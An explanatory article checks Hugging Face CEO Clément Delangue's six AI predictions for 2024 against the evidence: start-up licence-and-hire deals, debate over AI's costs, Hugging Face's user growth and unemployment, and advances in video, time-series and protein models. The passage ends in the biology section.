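# Clément Delangue's AI predictions for 2024 and how they fared

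## The six predictions and Delangue's own scoring

Clément Delangue, a French entrepreneur, runs Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and data for anyone to use. Around the start of December 2023, he published six short predictions about AI in 2024. On 2 December 2024, he publicly restated them, scored himself on each and published six more for 2025.

### Delangue and Hugging Face

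Delangue founded Hugging Face in 2016 with Julien Chaumond, an engineer, and Thomas Wolf, a scientist who had become a patent lawyer. Their first product was a chatbot for teenagers. The company changed direction in 2018, according to *Open-Sourcing the Future of AI*, Eifling's 2023 profile for the venture firm Sequoia Capital, an investor in Hugging Face. Google had released BERT, an early language model, in a form that worked only with Google's own software. Within a week, Delangue's team had a version running on a rival framework, and they gave it away. The code attracted engineers, and the founders gradually turned the company into a hub where those engineers could post their own work.

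Hugging Face had more than 2 million users and 400,000 models by late November 2023, according to Fannin (2023), in *After OpenAI drama, Hugging Face AI startup in France could emerge*. When Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion in September 2026, Jensen Huang (2026) reported more than 18 million users and 3 million models in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. The purchase still awaits regulatory approval and Delangue remains chief executive, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (4 December 2026).

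Most of what people do on the site is free. Sacra, an investment-research site, lists Hugging Face's sources of income as paid accounts ($9 a month for individuals and $20 for teams), managed private versions for large companies, usage fees, and commissions from cloud providers to which it refers customers. Sacra puts annual recurring revenue at roughly $35 million at the end of 2023 and $150 million by August 2026. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times the later figure, so Nvidia is clearly paying for something other than current sales. That may be the site's position between the people who make models and the people who use them. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to a Reuters report summarised in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B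 Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

Delangue has a stake in his own forecasts. Each good model released for download brings traffic to Hugging Face, and far fewer people would need the site if the best models were available only through a few developers' own services. His prediction that open models would catch up is therefore also a prediction that his business would do well. The prediction of ten million "AI builders", the company's name for people who use its platform to make or adapt AI, is tied even more directly to his business. Quartz reported in a 2023 profile that ten million users was his growth milestone for 2024.

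Delangue seems to have believed in openness well before he made forecasts that favoured it. *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (Delangue, 2023), his June 2023 statement to the US Congress, describes Hugging Face's mission as democratising good machine learning, and Quartz quotes his complaint at the hearing about a few rich companies that give little or no access to their systems. But openness also serves his company's interests, which is a reason to check his scores rather than accept them. An Ars Technica article of November 2025, *“We’re in an LLM bubble,” Hugging Face CEO says*, makes the same caveat about his later forecast that many specialised models would win out over a few giant ones, because Hugging Face hosts such models.

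### Open and closed models

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that learns from large amounts of text to produce and work with language. Training sets the values of a very large set of numbers called the model's parameters, or "weights". Anyone with those numbers and strong enough hardware can run the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers access only through its own service, so it can raise the price, change the model or withdraw it. OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model in late 2023, was closed. With an open-weight model, the developer posts the weights for download. Anyone can then run a copy on their own machines and train it further for a special purpose, regardless of what the developer does later.

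In the strict sense, "open source" also requires the code, information about the training data, and a licence that lets others study, change and share the result. Many developers publish only the weights. Huang named open-source and open-weight models separately when he announced the purchase. Delangue used "open-source" throughout his list, but the model he later offered as proof, QwQ from the Chinese company Alibaba, came with downloadable weights and without its training data. It is only fair to read his "open-source LLMs" as open-weight ones, because the strict sense would make his prediction much harder to fulfil and he gives no sign of having meant it.

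### What he predicted, and why

Turing Post's *FOD#31*, an issue of an AI newsletter from early December 2023, dates the list to the previous week, in the last days of November or the first days of December. The wording below comes from December 2024, when Delangue restated the list on his company's site under the account name clem (2024), and it may differ from the original.

1. "A hyped AI company" would "go bankrupt or get acquired for a ridiculously low price".
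2. "Open-source LLMs will reach the level of the best closed-source LLMs".
3. "Big breakthroughs in AI for video, time-series, biology and chemistry".
4. "We will talk much more about the cost (monetary and environmental) of AI".
5. "A popular media will be mostly AI-generated".
6. "10 millions AI builders on Hugging Face leading to no increase of unemployment".

Time series are measurements ordered in time, such as sales or temperatures, which people use for forecasting. The last item uses "leading to" to join two forecasts, a head count and a claim about the labour market. The head count alone was ambitious because it required about a fivefold rise from the 2 million users that Fannin had reported about a week earlier.

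Delangue gave no reasons in the list, but some came out at a press briefing that Hugging Face held the same week, where he took questions with Margaret Mitchell, the company's chief ethics scientist, and their colleague Irene Solaiman. Turing Post, which attended, reports a discussion of whether AI that runs in the cloud can pay for itself. A company that offers a large model online needs data-centre processors to answer every request, so its costs grow with use and its income may not keep up. The newsletter also reports the phrase "cloud money laundering", which it explains as heavy investment in AI with returns that are neither clear nor quick. The phrase suggests a more serious charge, that cloud companies invest in start-ups and get the money back as payment for computing, but Turing Post does not go that far.

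That doubt is the closest thing on record to an argument for the first prediction and for the monetary half of the fourth. If a start-up loses money on each user, a valuation that investors set in a burst of enthusiasm has little to support it. The idea was plausible that week. Turing Post immediately connected the first prediction with rumours that Stability AI, known for its image generator, was in financial trouble and might be for sale, and it described Character AI, a chatbot company valued at over $1 billion, as a takeover target.

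On the environmental half, the briefing's message was that companies should weigh profit against long-term sustainability. Turing Post also pointed readers to *Power Hungry Processing*, which found that general-purpose models use more energy and cause more emissions than single-task models. In the study, one version of the image generator Stable Diffusion produced 1,594 grams of carbon dioxide per thousand images, about as much as an average petrol car over 4.1 miles. That is roughly 1.6 grams an image, which matters only at great volume. The study's comparison of model types also favours the smaller, specialised models that Hugging Face hosts in large numbers. The newsletter records no argument from the briefing on biology, chemistry, media or jobs.

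### The marks of December 2024

Delangue scored his predictions with green ticks, red circles and, for the last one, an arrow labelled "soon". Three of the six contain more than one claim, and he marked two of those in parts. Splitting them as he did, with each field of science counted separately, gives ten claims in total.

| Claim | His mark | Evidence he named |
|---|---|---|
| A hyped AI company goes bankrupt or sells very cheaply | Hit | Inflection AI and Adept, two start-ups |
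| Open LLMs reach the level of the best closed ones | Hit | QwQ "and dozens of others" |
| Big breakthrough in video | Hit | None |
| Big breakthrough in time series | Miss | None |
| Big breakthrough in biology | Miss | None |
| Big breakthrough in chemistry | Miss | None |
| Much more talk about monetary cost | Hit | None |
| Much more talk about environmental cost | Miss | None |
| A popular medium is mostly AI-generated | Hit | NotebookLM, a Google tool that turns documents into podcast-style audio |
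| Ten million AI builders, with no rise in unemployment | Pending | 7 million builders so far |

Delangue's scoring gives five hits, four misses and one pending claim. Counted by whole predictions, he has three clean hits out of six. With partial credit for the two mixed predictions and none for the pending one, he scores 3.75 out of six, or 62.5%. These figures mean little until someone checks his marks. He lists no evidence for two of the five hits, and for the other three he gives only a few names, without figures or dates. To his credit, he conceded four claims unprompted, and he could easily have left biology and chemistry vague.

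He also scored his predictions on 2 December, with a month of the year left. For most of them, scoring early could only hurt him, because a prediction that had already come true, such as a bankruptcy, would stay true, while one that hadn't could still do so by the end of the year. The second prediction was an exception, since a closed developer could release a better model and reopen the gap after he had scored it. Both open and closed developers released or announced major models in those last four weeks.

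The pending mark is also generous because the count was only 7 million with 29 days left to reach 10 million, so the prediction was on course to miss. The word "soon" effectively extends the deadline. Delangue also reported nothing about unemployment, which was the second half of the prediction.

The list for 2025, in the same post, repeats the prediction about biology and chemistry in nearly the same words but drops time series. It raises the target for AI builders to 15 million and replaces the prediction of no harm to jobs with a more hopeful one, the first signs of AI's potential for economic and employment growth. The other four forecasts are a first major public protest related to AI, a big company losing at least half its market value because of AI, at least 100,000 pre-orders for personal AI robots, and China starting to lead the AI race. The list has more numbers than the one for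 2024, which makes several of its predictions easier to check.

### Why the list is hard to score

Delangue gave no probabilities, so his predictions can't be scored with a standard measure such as the Brier score. That score is a penalty of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 90% forecast gets a penalty of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast gets 0.25 either way. The measure rewards forecasters for judging how confident they should be. Marking predictions only as right or wrong doesn't do this, and it gives a safe prediction the same credit as a risky one. With all the AI start-ups then in business, it was fairly safe to predict that a hyped one would fail within a year. The prediction about open models was risky, and the investor Rob Toews forecast the opposite for the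 same year.

Delangue also set hardly any thresholds; the only number on his list is ten million builders. In *Nine Big Predictions for AI in 2024*, the technology writer Daniel Jeffries made a forecast very similar to Delangue's second, but more specific. He predicted that an open-weight model would equal or beat GPT-4 on most major benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models. "Major" is open to dispute, but Jeffries named the model to beat and the kind of test. Delangue's "best closed-source LLMs" could mean the best at the time of writing or the best at the end of 2024, and models can improve a lot in a year. Jeffries also said which of his nine predictions he was most sure of, and that he had needed persuading about the open-weight one.

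The predictions' vague wording also makes them hard to score. It is unclear how much hype makes a company "hyped", and a price can be ridiculously low compared with the last valuation and still repay every investor. "Big breakthroughs" might mean a scientific result, a product or a prize, and "a popular media" might mean a whole medium, such as podcasts, or a single outlet. A reader in the thread under the clem post raised the same problem with another commenter's forecast of a revolutionary AI tutor, writing "Depends on your definition of revolutionary."

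The wording of the predictions also affects how easily they can come true. The first contains an "or", so either of two events would fulfill it. The third joins four fields with "and", so as a single claim it requires all four to deliver. If each field had an even chance, independent of the others, the probability of that would be one in sixteen. Delangue marked the four fields separately, so a failure in one would not make the whole prediction wrong.

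Each prediction can be read strictly or loosely, which keeps these problems separate. On the strict reading, a prediction must come true exactly as worded by 31 December 2024. On the loose reading, it is enough that what Delangue was pointing at happened in substance. If there were 9.9 million builders at the deadline, 100,000 short of the target, the prediction would fail on the strict reading but pass on the loose one. The strict reading is sometimes more lenient. Taken literally, the fourth prediction is only about how much people talk about the cost of AI, so a year of loud, ill-informed talk would satisfy it.

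## Company failures, the cost of AI, and jobs

Delangue cited Inflection AI and Adept as evidence for his first prediction, but neither company went bankrupt or was legally acquired. Both made what can be called a licence-and-hire deal, in which a large company hires most of a start-up's staff and pays to license its technology without buying the company. Whether his prediction was correct depends largely on how one interprets these deals.

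### How a licence-and-hire deal works

Inflection's deal with Microsoft is the best documented, because Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), investigated it. Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. It built its own language models and a free chatbot, Pi, designed to be a sympathetic companion as well as to answer questions.

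The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes the steps. In March 2024 Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's staff, and almost all of them moved, including Suleyman and Simonyan. Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, so Inflection could keep using and selling the same models. It also paid for a waiver of any legal claims by Inflection and its shareholders over the hiring. Microsoft eased the terms of its existing credit line to Inflection and agreed to lend back some of the engineers for a transition period. Inflection got a new chief executive and switched its focus from consumers to business customers.

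The start-up then passes much of the licence fee on to its investors. Greylock, Dragoneer and some others were to get back 1.5 times what they had put into Inflection, according to Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* (2024). The founders and engineers who move get new pay packages; Suleyman's included Microsoft shares he would receive over ten years. Griffith and Metz reported in *New AI deal* (August 2024) that the employees who stay behind usually get no share of the money.

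Three people who had worked on such deals told Griffith and Metz that the buyers wanted to avoid regulatory scrutiny. Microsoft gave the CMA another reason, saying it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and had no use for Pi or its users. Both could be true. The CMA ruled that the deal counted as a merger because a team and its know-how can amount to a business, and Microsoft had in substance acquired Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots.

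It cleared the merger because Inflection was too weak a competitor to matter. In February 2024 Pi ranked tenth of 14 chatbots by web visits in Britain, with at most 5% of visits, and it was not gaining on its rivals. Microsoft argued that subscriptions from so few users were unlikely to pay for developing new models. Hugging Face had raised a similar doubt at its briefing the previous winter.

### How low the prices were

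Microsoft paid $620 million for the licence and $33 million for the waiver, according to Fast Company's *Microsoft's Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion*. The $653 million total is about 16% of the $4 billion at which investors had valued Inflection, and less than 44% of the money Inflection had raised, which the technology writer M.G. Siegler put at over $1.5 billion.

It is odd, then, that investors made a profit. Fast Company's source said that first-round investors would get $1.50 for each dollar they put in and second-round investors $1.10. If they had invested $1.5 billion in cash, repaying them at even the lower rate would have cost $1.65 billion, two and a half times what Microsoft paid. Yet Inflection expected to pay its shareholders only $380 million, which at those rates repays between $250 million and $345 million of investment. Siegler guessed that a large part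 of the $1.5 billion may have come from Microsoft itself, much of it as credit for cloud computing, which would explain the gap. If so, the price was very low compared with the reported funding but not with the cash that outside investors had at risk.

Adept built AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in office software. In June 2024 Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and most of his team. GeekWire's *Amazon hires founders from well-funded enterprise AI startup Adept* reported that around 20 of roughly 100 employees stayed. A *Letter to FTC, DOJ on AI competition* from Senator Wyden's office cites a report that close to 66% went to Amazon, which would mean more stayed. Griffith and Metz reported a licence fee of at least $330 million, and Amazon offered another $100 million in bonuses to those who joined. Adept had raised $414 million and was valued at $1 billion.

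Here too the investors did better than the fee suggests. They would roughly recover their $414 million and the company would keep about $25 million, according to Semafor's *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* (2024). Those sums total $439 million, so either Adept still had a good deal of cash or Amazon paid well over the reported minimum. Semafor's reporter thought the investors were unhappy anyway, because venture funds need a few very large gains to make up for their many losses. Adept said that continuing its original plan "would've required spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked Amazon for details of the deal, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says* (2024).

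Deals of this kind can also fetch a high price. In a third, in August 2024, Google rehired Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. Investors had last valued the company at $1 billion, and Google bought them out at about $2.5 billion, according to Axios' *Google's deal for Character.AI is about fundraising fatigue* (2024). Quartz, citing the Wall Street Journal, put the total at $2.7 billion, while Griffith and Metz put it at $3 billion. Character.AI had raised only $193 million, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. Turing Post had been right to expect a takeover, but Google paid well over the last valuation.

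Even so, Character.AI retreated much as the other two had. It stopped training its own models and planned to build on open ones such as Meta's Llama. In 2023 it had hoped to raise money at a valuation above $5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Google seems to have paid mostly for people. Shazeer alone owned 30% to 40% of Character.AI and stood to make $750 million to $1 billion.

Graphcore, a British maker of AI chips, best fits Delangue's wording, though he did not name it. The Japanese investment company SoftBank bought it outright in July 2024 but did not disclose the price. Investors had put in nearly $700 million and had valued the company at $2.8 billion in 2020. Sifted's *Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation* (2024) cites sources who said the price was less than the total investment. Semafor's *SoftBank acquires UK chipmaker Graphcore as it pushes into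 AI* (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal figure of over $600 million, while Jon Peddie Research's *SoftBank buys Graphcore* cites one investor's figure of about £400 million ($517 million). Graphcore's chief executive, Nigel Toon, denied a report of $500 million. He confirmed that employees with ordinary shares would get nothing. Many venture investors hold preference shares, which entitle them to be paid first, and in this sale nothing was left after those payments.

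| Company | Reported payment | Share of peak valuation | Share of money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | $653 million | 16% | under 44% |
| Adept | at least $330 million | 33% or more | 80% or more |
| Character.AI | $2.7 billion | 270% | about 14 times |
| Graphcore | $517 million to just over $600 million | 18% to 21% | 74% to 86% |

The figures in the table are not fully comparable, because only SoftBank bought a whole company. Fast Company's source put the Inflection deal, including staff pay, at more than $1 billion, or a quarter of the valuation.

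### Whether the first prediction came true

On the loose reading, Delangue's prediction came true. Within two years of its founding, Inflection had lost nearly all its staff and given up its main product, in a deal worth a sixth of its valuation. Adept is a weaker example because its investors roughly broke even, but it also abandoned the plan that had made it famous.

The prediction is harder to defend on a strict reading. Nobody acquired Inflection or Adept in the ordinary legal sense, although the CMA's ruling gives Delangue a reasonable argument for Inflection. It is also hard to call a price ridiculously low when it returns investors' money with a profit. Graphcore fits better, because SoftBank clearly acquired it and paid about a fifth of its peak valuation. The hype around Graphcore had arguably faded by the end of 2023, when its investors were already writing down their shares. But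 Delangue did not say when the hype had to occur, so the prediction narrowly holds on the strict reading too.

Neither hit shows much foresight, because any of many companies could have produced it. Suppose there were 20 hyped AI start-ups at the end of 2023, each with an independent 5% chance of failing or selling cheaply within a year. The chance of at least one doing so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. At 10% each, it is 88%. Start-up closures are common. Carta, whose software many American start-ups use to keep track of their shareholders, counted 966 among its customers in 2024, up from 769 in 2023. Most were little-known companies, in every kind of business, so the figure is only a rough guide to the risk for a celebrated AI company.

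In June 2024, Delangue said that about ten AI start-ups a week were telling him they would like Hugging Face to buy them, and that the number had risen "quite a lot" that year (Rachel Metz, 2024, *Hugging Face CEO says he hears from 10 AI founders a week*). That rate would mean about 500 approaches a year, though some founders may have approached him more than once, and a start-up that wants to sell is not necessarily failing. Hugging Face had just agreed to buy Argilla, a company with 13 employees, for $10 million.

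Naming the company that will fail is much harder. Radical Ventures' *10 AI Predictions for 2024* includes the investor Rob Toews's forecast that Stability AI would shut down. The choice looked sensible, since Stability had reportedly found little interest from buyers. But in June 2024 a group of investors that included Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, put in new money, and a new chief executive took over. Radical Ventures reported that Toews marked his forecast wrong at the end of the year. He took a bigger risk than Delangue by naming a company, which arguably makes his wrong forecast more informative than Delangue's correct one.

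### The argument over cost

Delangue scored his fourth prediction as a hit for talk about monetary cost and a miss for the environment, which he marked with a crying face. The hit is easier to accept than the miss. In June 2024 David Cahn, a partner at Sequoia Capital, published *AI's $600B Question*, an estimate of how much revenue would justify the spending on AI chips. He started from the roughly $150 billion a year he expected Nvidia to be earning from data centres by the end of 2024. He doubled it because chips account for only about half the cost of a data centre, then doubled it again because the companies that use the computing need a profit margin, which gave $600 billion a year. The same calculation had given $200 billion in September 2023, and AI revenue was far below both figures.

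Goldman Sachs published *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* the same month. Companies planned to spend about $1 trillion on AI in the coming years, and Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research, asked what trillion-dollar problem it would solve. The economist Daron Acemoglu told the bank that AI would raise US productivity by only about 0.5% over ten years, while Joseph Briggs, a Goldman economist, expected about 9%. They disagreed mainly about how many tasks AI could do cheaply enough to be worth automating, which nobody could observe in 2024.

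Toews had forecast that regulators would challenge "round-tripping", in which a cloud company books its own investment in a start-up as revenue. The phrase "cloud money laundering" seemed to hint at this practice. Toews marked the forecast right, and the FTC opened a study in January 2024 of start-ups' deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

Scoring Delangue's environmental prediction as a miss looks too harsh. In their 2024 environmental reports, Google reported emissions 48% above their 2019 level, and Microsoft reported emissions about 29% above their 2020 level. Google attributed the rise mainly to its data centres' electricity use and its suppliers, and Microsoft to building new data centres. In September, Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner would restart for the purpose. Google and Amazon announced deals for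 new kinds of reactor in October. Journalists widely covered these events as a story about AI's demand for energy.

Delangue's mark is defensible, because the nuclear deals were at least as much about securing enough power as about emissions, and a company can publish a bad figure without changing its plans. But the crying face suggests that he was grading whether the industry cared, whereas his prediction was only about talk. A proper test would compare each subject's share of AI news articles or searches in 2023 and 2024, to exclude any general rise in interest in AI. Delangue gave no such figures for either half. Based on who was talking, both halves deserve at least a provisional hit, though the environmental one is less certain.

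Delangue returned to the subject in November 2025, saying there was an "LLM bubble" that "might be bursting next year" (Gülen, 2025, *Hugging Face CEO warns the massive LLM bubble could burst next year*). He meant the valuations of companies that build large language models, not those of AI as a whole. With less than a month of 2026 left, the bubble had not burst, and the price Nvidia offered for Hugging Face suggests that buyers were still willing to pay a lot for a stake in AI.

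### Ten million builders and the unemployment rate

The public counts that bear on the sixth prediction, of ten million AI builders, run as follows.

| Date | Count | Term used |
|---|---|---|
| Late November 2023 | more than 2 million | users |
| 17 October 2024 | 5 million | AI builders |
| 2 December 2024 | 7 million | AI builders |
| 24 June 2025 | 10 million | registered developers |
| 6 July 2026 | 15 million | AI builders |
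| September 2026 | more than 18 million | users |

The October 2024 figure is from the description of The MAD Podcast's *The $4.5B Platform Driving the Open Source AI Revolution* (2024), and the June 2025 figure is from TBPN Digest's *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on hitting 10M developers* (2025). Delangue (2026) shared the 15 million figure on X.

The changing terms probably all describe registered accounts, but the counts imply uneven growth. They rise by 2 million in the 46 days between October and December 2024, or about 43,000 a day, then by 3 million over the next 204 days, or under 15,000 a day. Growth may have slowed that sharply, but it is more likely that the October figure of 5 million was rounded and already some months old. At the slower rate, Hugging Face would have ended 2024 with about 7.4 million builders, a quarter short of the target. It reached ten million nearly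 six months late. The prediction failed on a strict reading, but on a looser one it was a good forecast of growth with the wrong date.

It is less clear that the people behind these accounts build anything, since anyone can register just to download a model or try a demo. In an interview with Turing Post, Delangue said he expected the number of AI builders to grow from "a few million today" to tens of millions and perhaps 100 million. He counted people who train or adapt models as builders. By that definition, Hugging Face may still have fewer than ten million builders.

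Delangue also predicted that these builders would lead to "no increase of unemployment". The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put average unemployment at 3.6% in 2023 and 4.0% in 2024. The International Labour Organization put the world rate at about 5% in both years. Delangue did not say whether he meant the United States or the world. Taken literally, his claim was wrong for the United States and roughly right for the world.

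Neither result has much to do with AI builders. Unemployment changes with interest rates, consumer demand and the number of people looking for work, and any effect of a software platform would be far too small to detect. Seven million accounts equal about 0.2% of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers, and many of their owners already had jobs. Testing the claim would require knowing what unemployment would have been without AI builders. Researchers could partly estimate that by comparing similar firms or regions where more and fewer people took up AI development, but not by comparing two national averages. The wording also makes the jobs claim depend on there being ten million builders, and there were fewer than that in 2024.

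Delangue has since made the claim bolder and more conditional. In July 2026 he wrote that AI would "create tons of jobs", provided that a few companies did not monopolise it, and suggested that there could be 100 million builders in 2028. Hugging Face does best in a market without such a monopoly, and Delangue could point to one as the reason if the jobs do not appear.

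## Video, time series, biology, chemistry and AI-generated media

A "big breakthrough" in Delangue's third prediction could mean a scientific result, a release that others can build on, or a tool that changes how someone works. Most of his marks for the four fields hold up under any of these definitions, but whether biology was a miss, as he marked it, depends heavily on which one he meant.

### Video

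At the end of 2023, anyone could make a video from a written prompt, but only a very short one. Runway's Gen-2 made clips of a few seconds. Stability AI had just released an open model, and *Stable Video Diffusion* (2023) compared 3.89-second samples from it with Gen-2's. According to Moore's *Why 2023 Was AI Video’s Breakout Year* (2024), most of the dozens of products then in use made clips of three or four seconds and could not reliably keep a character looking the same.

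On 15 February 2024 OpenAI previewed Sora, which could generate a full minute of high-definition video. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) outlines the method. The system compresses a video and cuts it into patches, each covering a small part of the picture over a short time. During training the model receives patches with random noise added and learns to predict the clean ones. To make a new video, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. It processes many frames together, which helps it keep a person consistent even when something hides them or they leave the picture. OpenAI wrote that this worked often but not always, and that the model showed glass shattering incorrectly.

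Rivals followed within months.

| System | Date | Longest clip | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora (preview) | February 2024 | 1 minute | selected testers |
| Veo (Google) | May 2024 | over a minute | invited creators |
| Kling (Kuaishou) | June 2024 | 2 minutes | invited testers |
| Gen-3 Alpha (Runway) | June 2024 | 10 seconds | paying customers, from July |
| HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | December 2024 | 5 seconds, as tested | anyone, by download |
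| Sora (release) | December 2024 | 20 seconds | ChatGPT subscribers |

The figures for Veo, Kling and Gen-3 Alpha come from Google's *New generative media models and tools, built with and for creators*, TechNode's *Kuaishou unveils Sora-like model, claims it can generate two-minute videos* (2024) and SiliconANGLE's *Runway debuts new Gen-3 Alpha model for generating videos* (2024). The longest clips came from models that few people could try. When OpenAI opened Sora to subscribers on 9 December, it limited clips to 20 seconds and acknowledged in *Sora is here* (2024) that the model often produced unrealistic physics. Rendering time was one obstacle, as Sora could take 10 to 20 minutes to render a three-second clip, according to *Generative Video Takes Off*, a review of the year. Still, 10 or 20 seconds of steady, detailed video was a large improvement on Gen-2.

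Open models improved too. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, released HunyuanVideo, a model with 13 billion parameters, the day after Delangue posted his marks. *HunyuanVideo* (2024) reports a test in which 60 professional evaluators judged videos from six models on 1,533 prompts. HunyuanVideo had the highest overall score, 41.3%, against 27.4% for Gen-3 Alpha and 24.8% for a model from Luma, another American start-up. It beat Gen-3 on movement and on following the prompt, but Gen-3 scored slightly higher on picture quality. Two unnamed Chinese commercial models came much closer overall, at 37.7% and 37.5%. Tencent ran the comparison itself and left out Sora and Veo, so the results support a claim that open video models had caught up with products on sale, but not that they had caught up with the best closed models.

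Delangue's prediction counts as correct under any of the three definitions, and it would have by the summer. It was a safe prediction, though. MIT Technology Review's *What's next for AI in 2024* (2024) made video one of its four trends for the year, and Runway's technology chief, Anastasis Germanidis, wrote in The Batch's *Hopes for 2024* that he expected quality and control to "continue to improve rapidly". By 2026 researchers were testing whether video models capture how objects behave, and Google's Veo 3 could simulate buoyancy and solve mazes without training on either, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026).

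### Time series

At the press briefing, Delangue explained his interest in time series by pointing to TimeGPT, a forecasting model that the start-up Nixtla had launched that autumn. He suggested combining such forecasts with text. For example, he said a payments company such as Stripe could combine patterns in its payment data with scammers' messages. According to Turing Post, he said this might beat the previous generation of fraud detection "by tenfold", and he expected a large effect on finance.

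Forecasters traditionally fit a separate model to each set of data. A shop trains a model on its own past sales, and that model is no use to a power company. A general-purpose "foundation model" trains once on a huge mixture of time series. It can then forecast a series that was not in its training data, because trends, weekly cycles and sudden jumps look much alike in sales, traffic and electricity use. Its parameters stay fixed, and it infers the new series' pattern from recent values that the user supplies.

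*A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (Das, Kong and colleagues, 2023) describes Google's version, TimesFM. Its training data included about 300 billion measurements of Wikipedia page views, along with search trends and artificial series. The model reads a series in patches of, say, 32 points and learns to predict the next 128. To forecast 256 points, it predicts 128, adds them to its input and predicts the other 128. Predicting only 32 points at a time would take eight rounds, each building on the errors of the last. Chronos, which Amazon released in March 2024, turns each value into one of a fixed set of symbols, so a language-model design can predict the next symbol much as it would the next word. Moirai, which Salesforce released the same month, predicts a range of possible values and can take in several related series at once.

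The results were good but not dramatic. Das and colleagues found that TimesFM came close to the best models trained specifically on each dataset. Amazon tested Chronos on 42 datasets and found that, on those it had not seen in training, it was about as accurate as models trained for them and occasionally better. Salesforce reported similar results for Moirai. *Foundation Time-Series AI Model for Realized Volatility Forecasting* (2025) reports a larger gain for TimesFM, of up to 25% over leading specialised models on one collection of data. But that paper also gives TimesFM's training data as just over 6 billion points, which matches only the artificial part, so the developers' more modest account is probably more reliable. The main gain in 2024 was that users could get a decent forecast without training a model.

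Other researchers had tried to forecast time series with language models trained on text. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) removed the language model from three popular systems of this kind, or replaced it with a small component with no prior training. They compared errors on 13 datasets using two measures, for 26 comparisons per system. A simplified version did better than the original in all 26 comparisons for one system, 22 for another and 19 for the third. The simplified versions also ran up to a thousand times faster.

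In those counts, a system lost if any of three stripped-down versions beat it. If all four were equally good, one of the three would do best about three-quarters of the time, or in 19.5 of 26 comparisons. So 19 losses suggest only that the language model made no difference, while 26 suggest that it did harm. In both cases it added computation without improving accuracy. Tan and colleagues also shuffled the input values and saw no appreciable change in accuracy, which is hard to explain if the language model was following the order of the values.

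This doesn't count against TimesFM or Chronos, which were trained on time series rather than text. It also doesn't refute Delangue's idea, which was to give a model useful text alongside the numbers. Tan and colleagues thought language models had more promise in that kind of task.

Recent general-purpose models usually beat simple methods on broad tests. On GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark that Salesforce started in 2024, the leading models' errors are roughly 30% smaller than those of a rule that repeats the last season's values. General-purpose models are less dependable on unusual data. *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (2025) found that simple linear models consistently beat several well-known general-purpose models at predicting demand on cloud computers, and that some of the general-purpose models' forecasts looked almost random.

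In May 2025 Stripe announced a model trained on tens of billions of payments. Stripe said the model had raised its detection rate by 64% for attacks on large businesses in which criminals test stolen card numbers to see which still work. Gautam Kedia of Stripe gave the rates as 59% before and 97% after. The share of attacks missed therefore fell from 41% to 3%, nearly fourteenfold, so by that measure Delangue's "tenfold" was about right. But the improvement came more than a year after his suggestion and for only one kind of fraud, and Stripe's announcement doesn't mention scammers' messages.

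It is therefore fair to score the prediction as a miss for 2024, unless an open release is enough to count as a hit, in which case Chronos and Moirai would both qualify. *The Complexity Router* (2026) examines when these models justify their cost, which researchers were still working out that year.

### Biology

Proteins carry out many of the functions of living cells, and a protein's function depends on the shape it folds into. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. By December 2023, biologists had been using Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 for more than two years to predict the shapes of single proteins and some groups of proteins. It could not show how a protein fits together with a drug or a strand of DNA, which drug designers often need to know.

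AlphaFold 3, announced in May 2024, could predict how proteins interact with other kinds of molecule. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs reported that it was at least 50% more accurate at this than earlier methods, and twice as accurate for some important types of interaction. On a standard test of 428 protein-and-drug pairs, it placed the drug within two angstroms (about the width of an atom) of its true position 76% of the time. Vina, a widely used traditional program, did so 52% of the time, even though it was given the protein's solved structure.

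Other groups built models that generate new molecules. ESM3, which the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced in June, generated a glowing protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with the nearest known one. Evo, from the Arc Institute and Stanford, was trained on 300 billion letters of DNA, mostly from bacteria and their viruses. Its developers used it to design new versions of Cas9, the protein that cuts DNA in gene editing, and one of the 11 they tested worked well. That success rate is useful because a researcher can make and test 11 proteins in a few weeks. The result was also the first working gene-editing system from a model that generated both the protein and its RNA guide.

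Google DeepMind at first offered AlphaFold 3 only through a website, with a daily limit and no commercial use, and many scientists protested that they could not check or extend it. It released the code in November, with the weights available to academics on request. By then others had built their own models. Chai-1, which the start-up Chai Discovery released in September, scored 77% on the same drug test. Boltz-1, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, followed in November under a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose. Its accuracy was similar to AlphaFold 3's, according to Radical Ventures, an investor in a company that helped develop it. An open model had matched the closed one in about six months, the kind of event Delangue usually celebrates.

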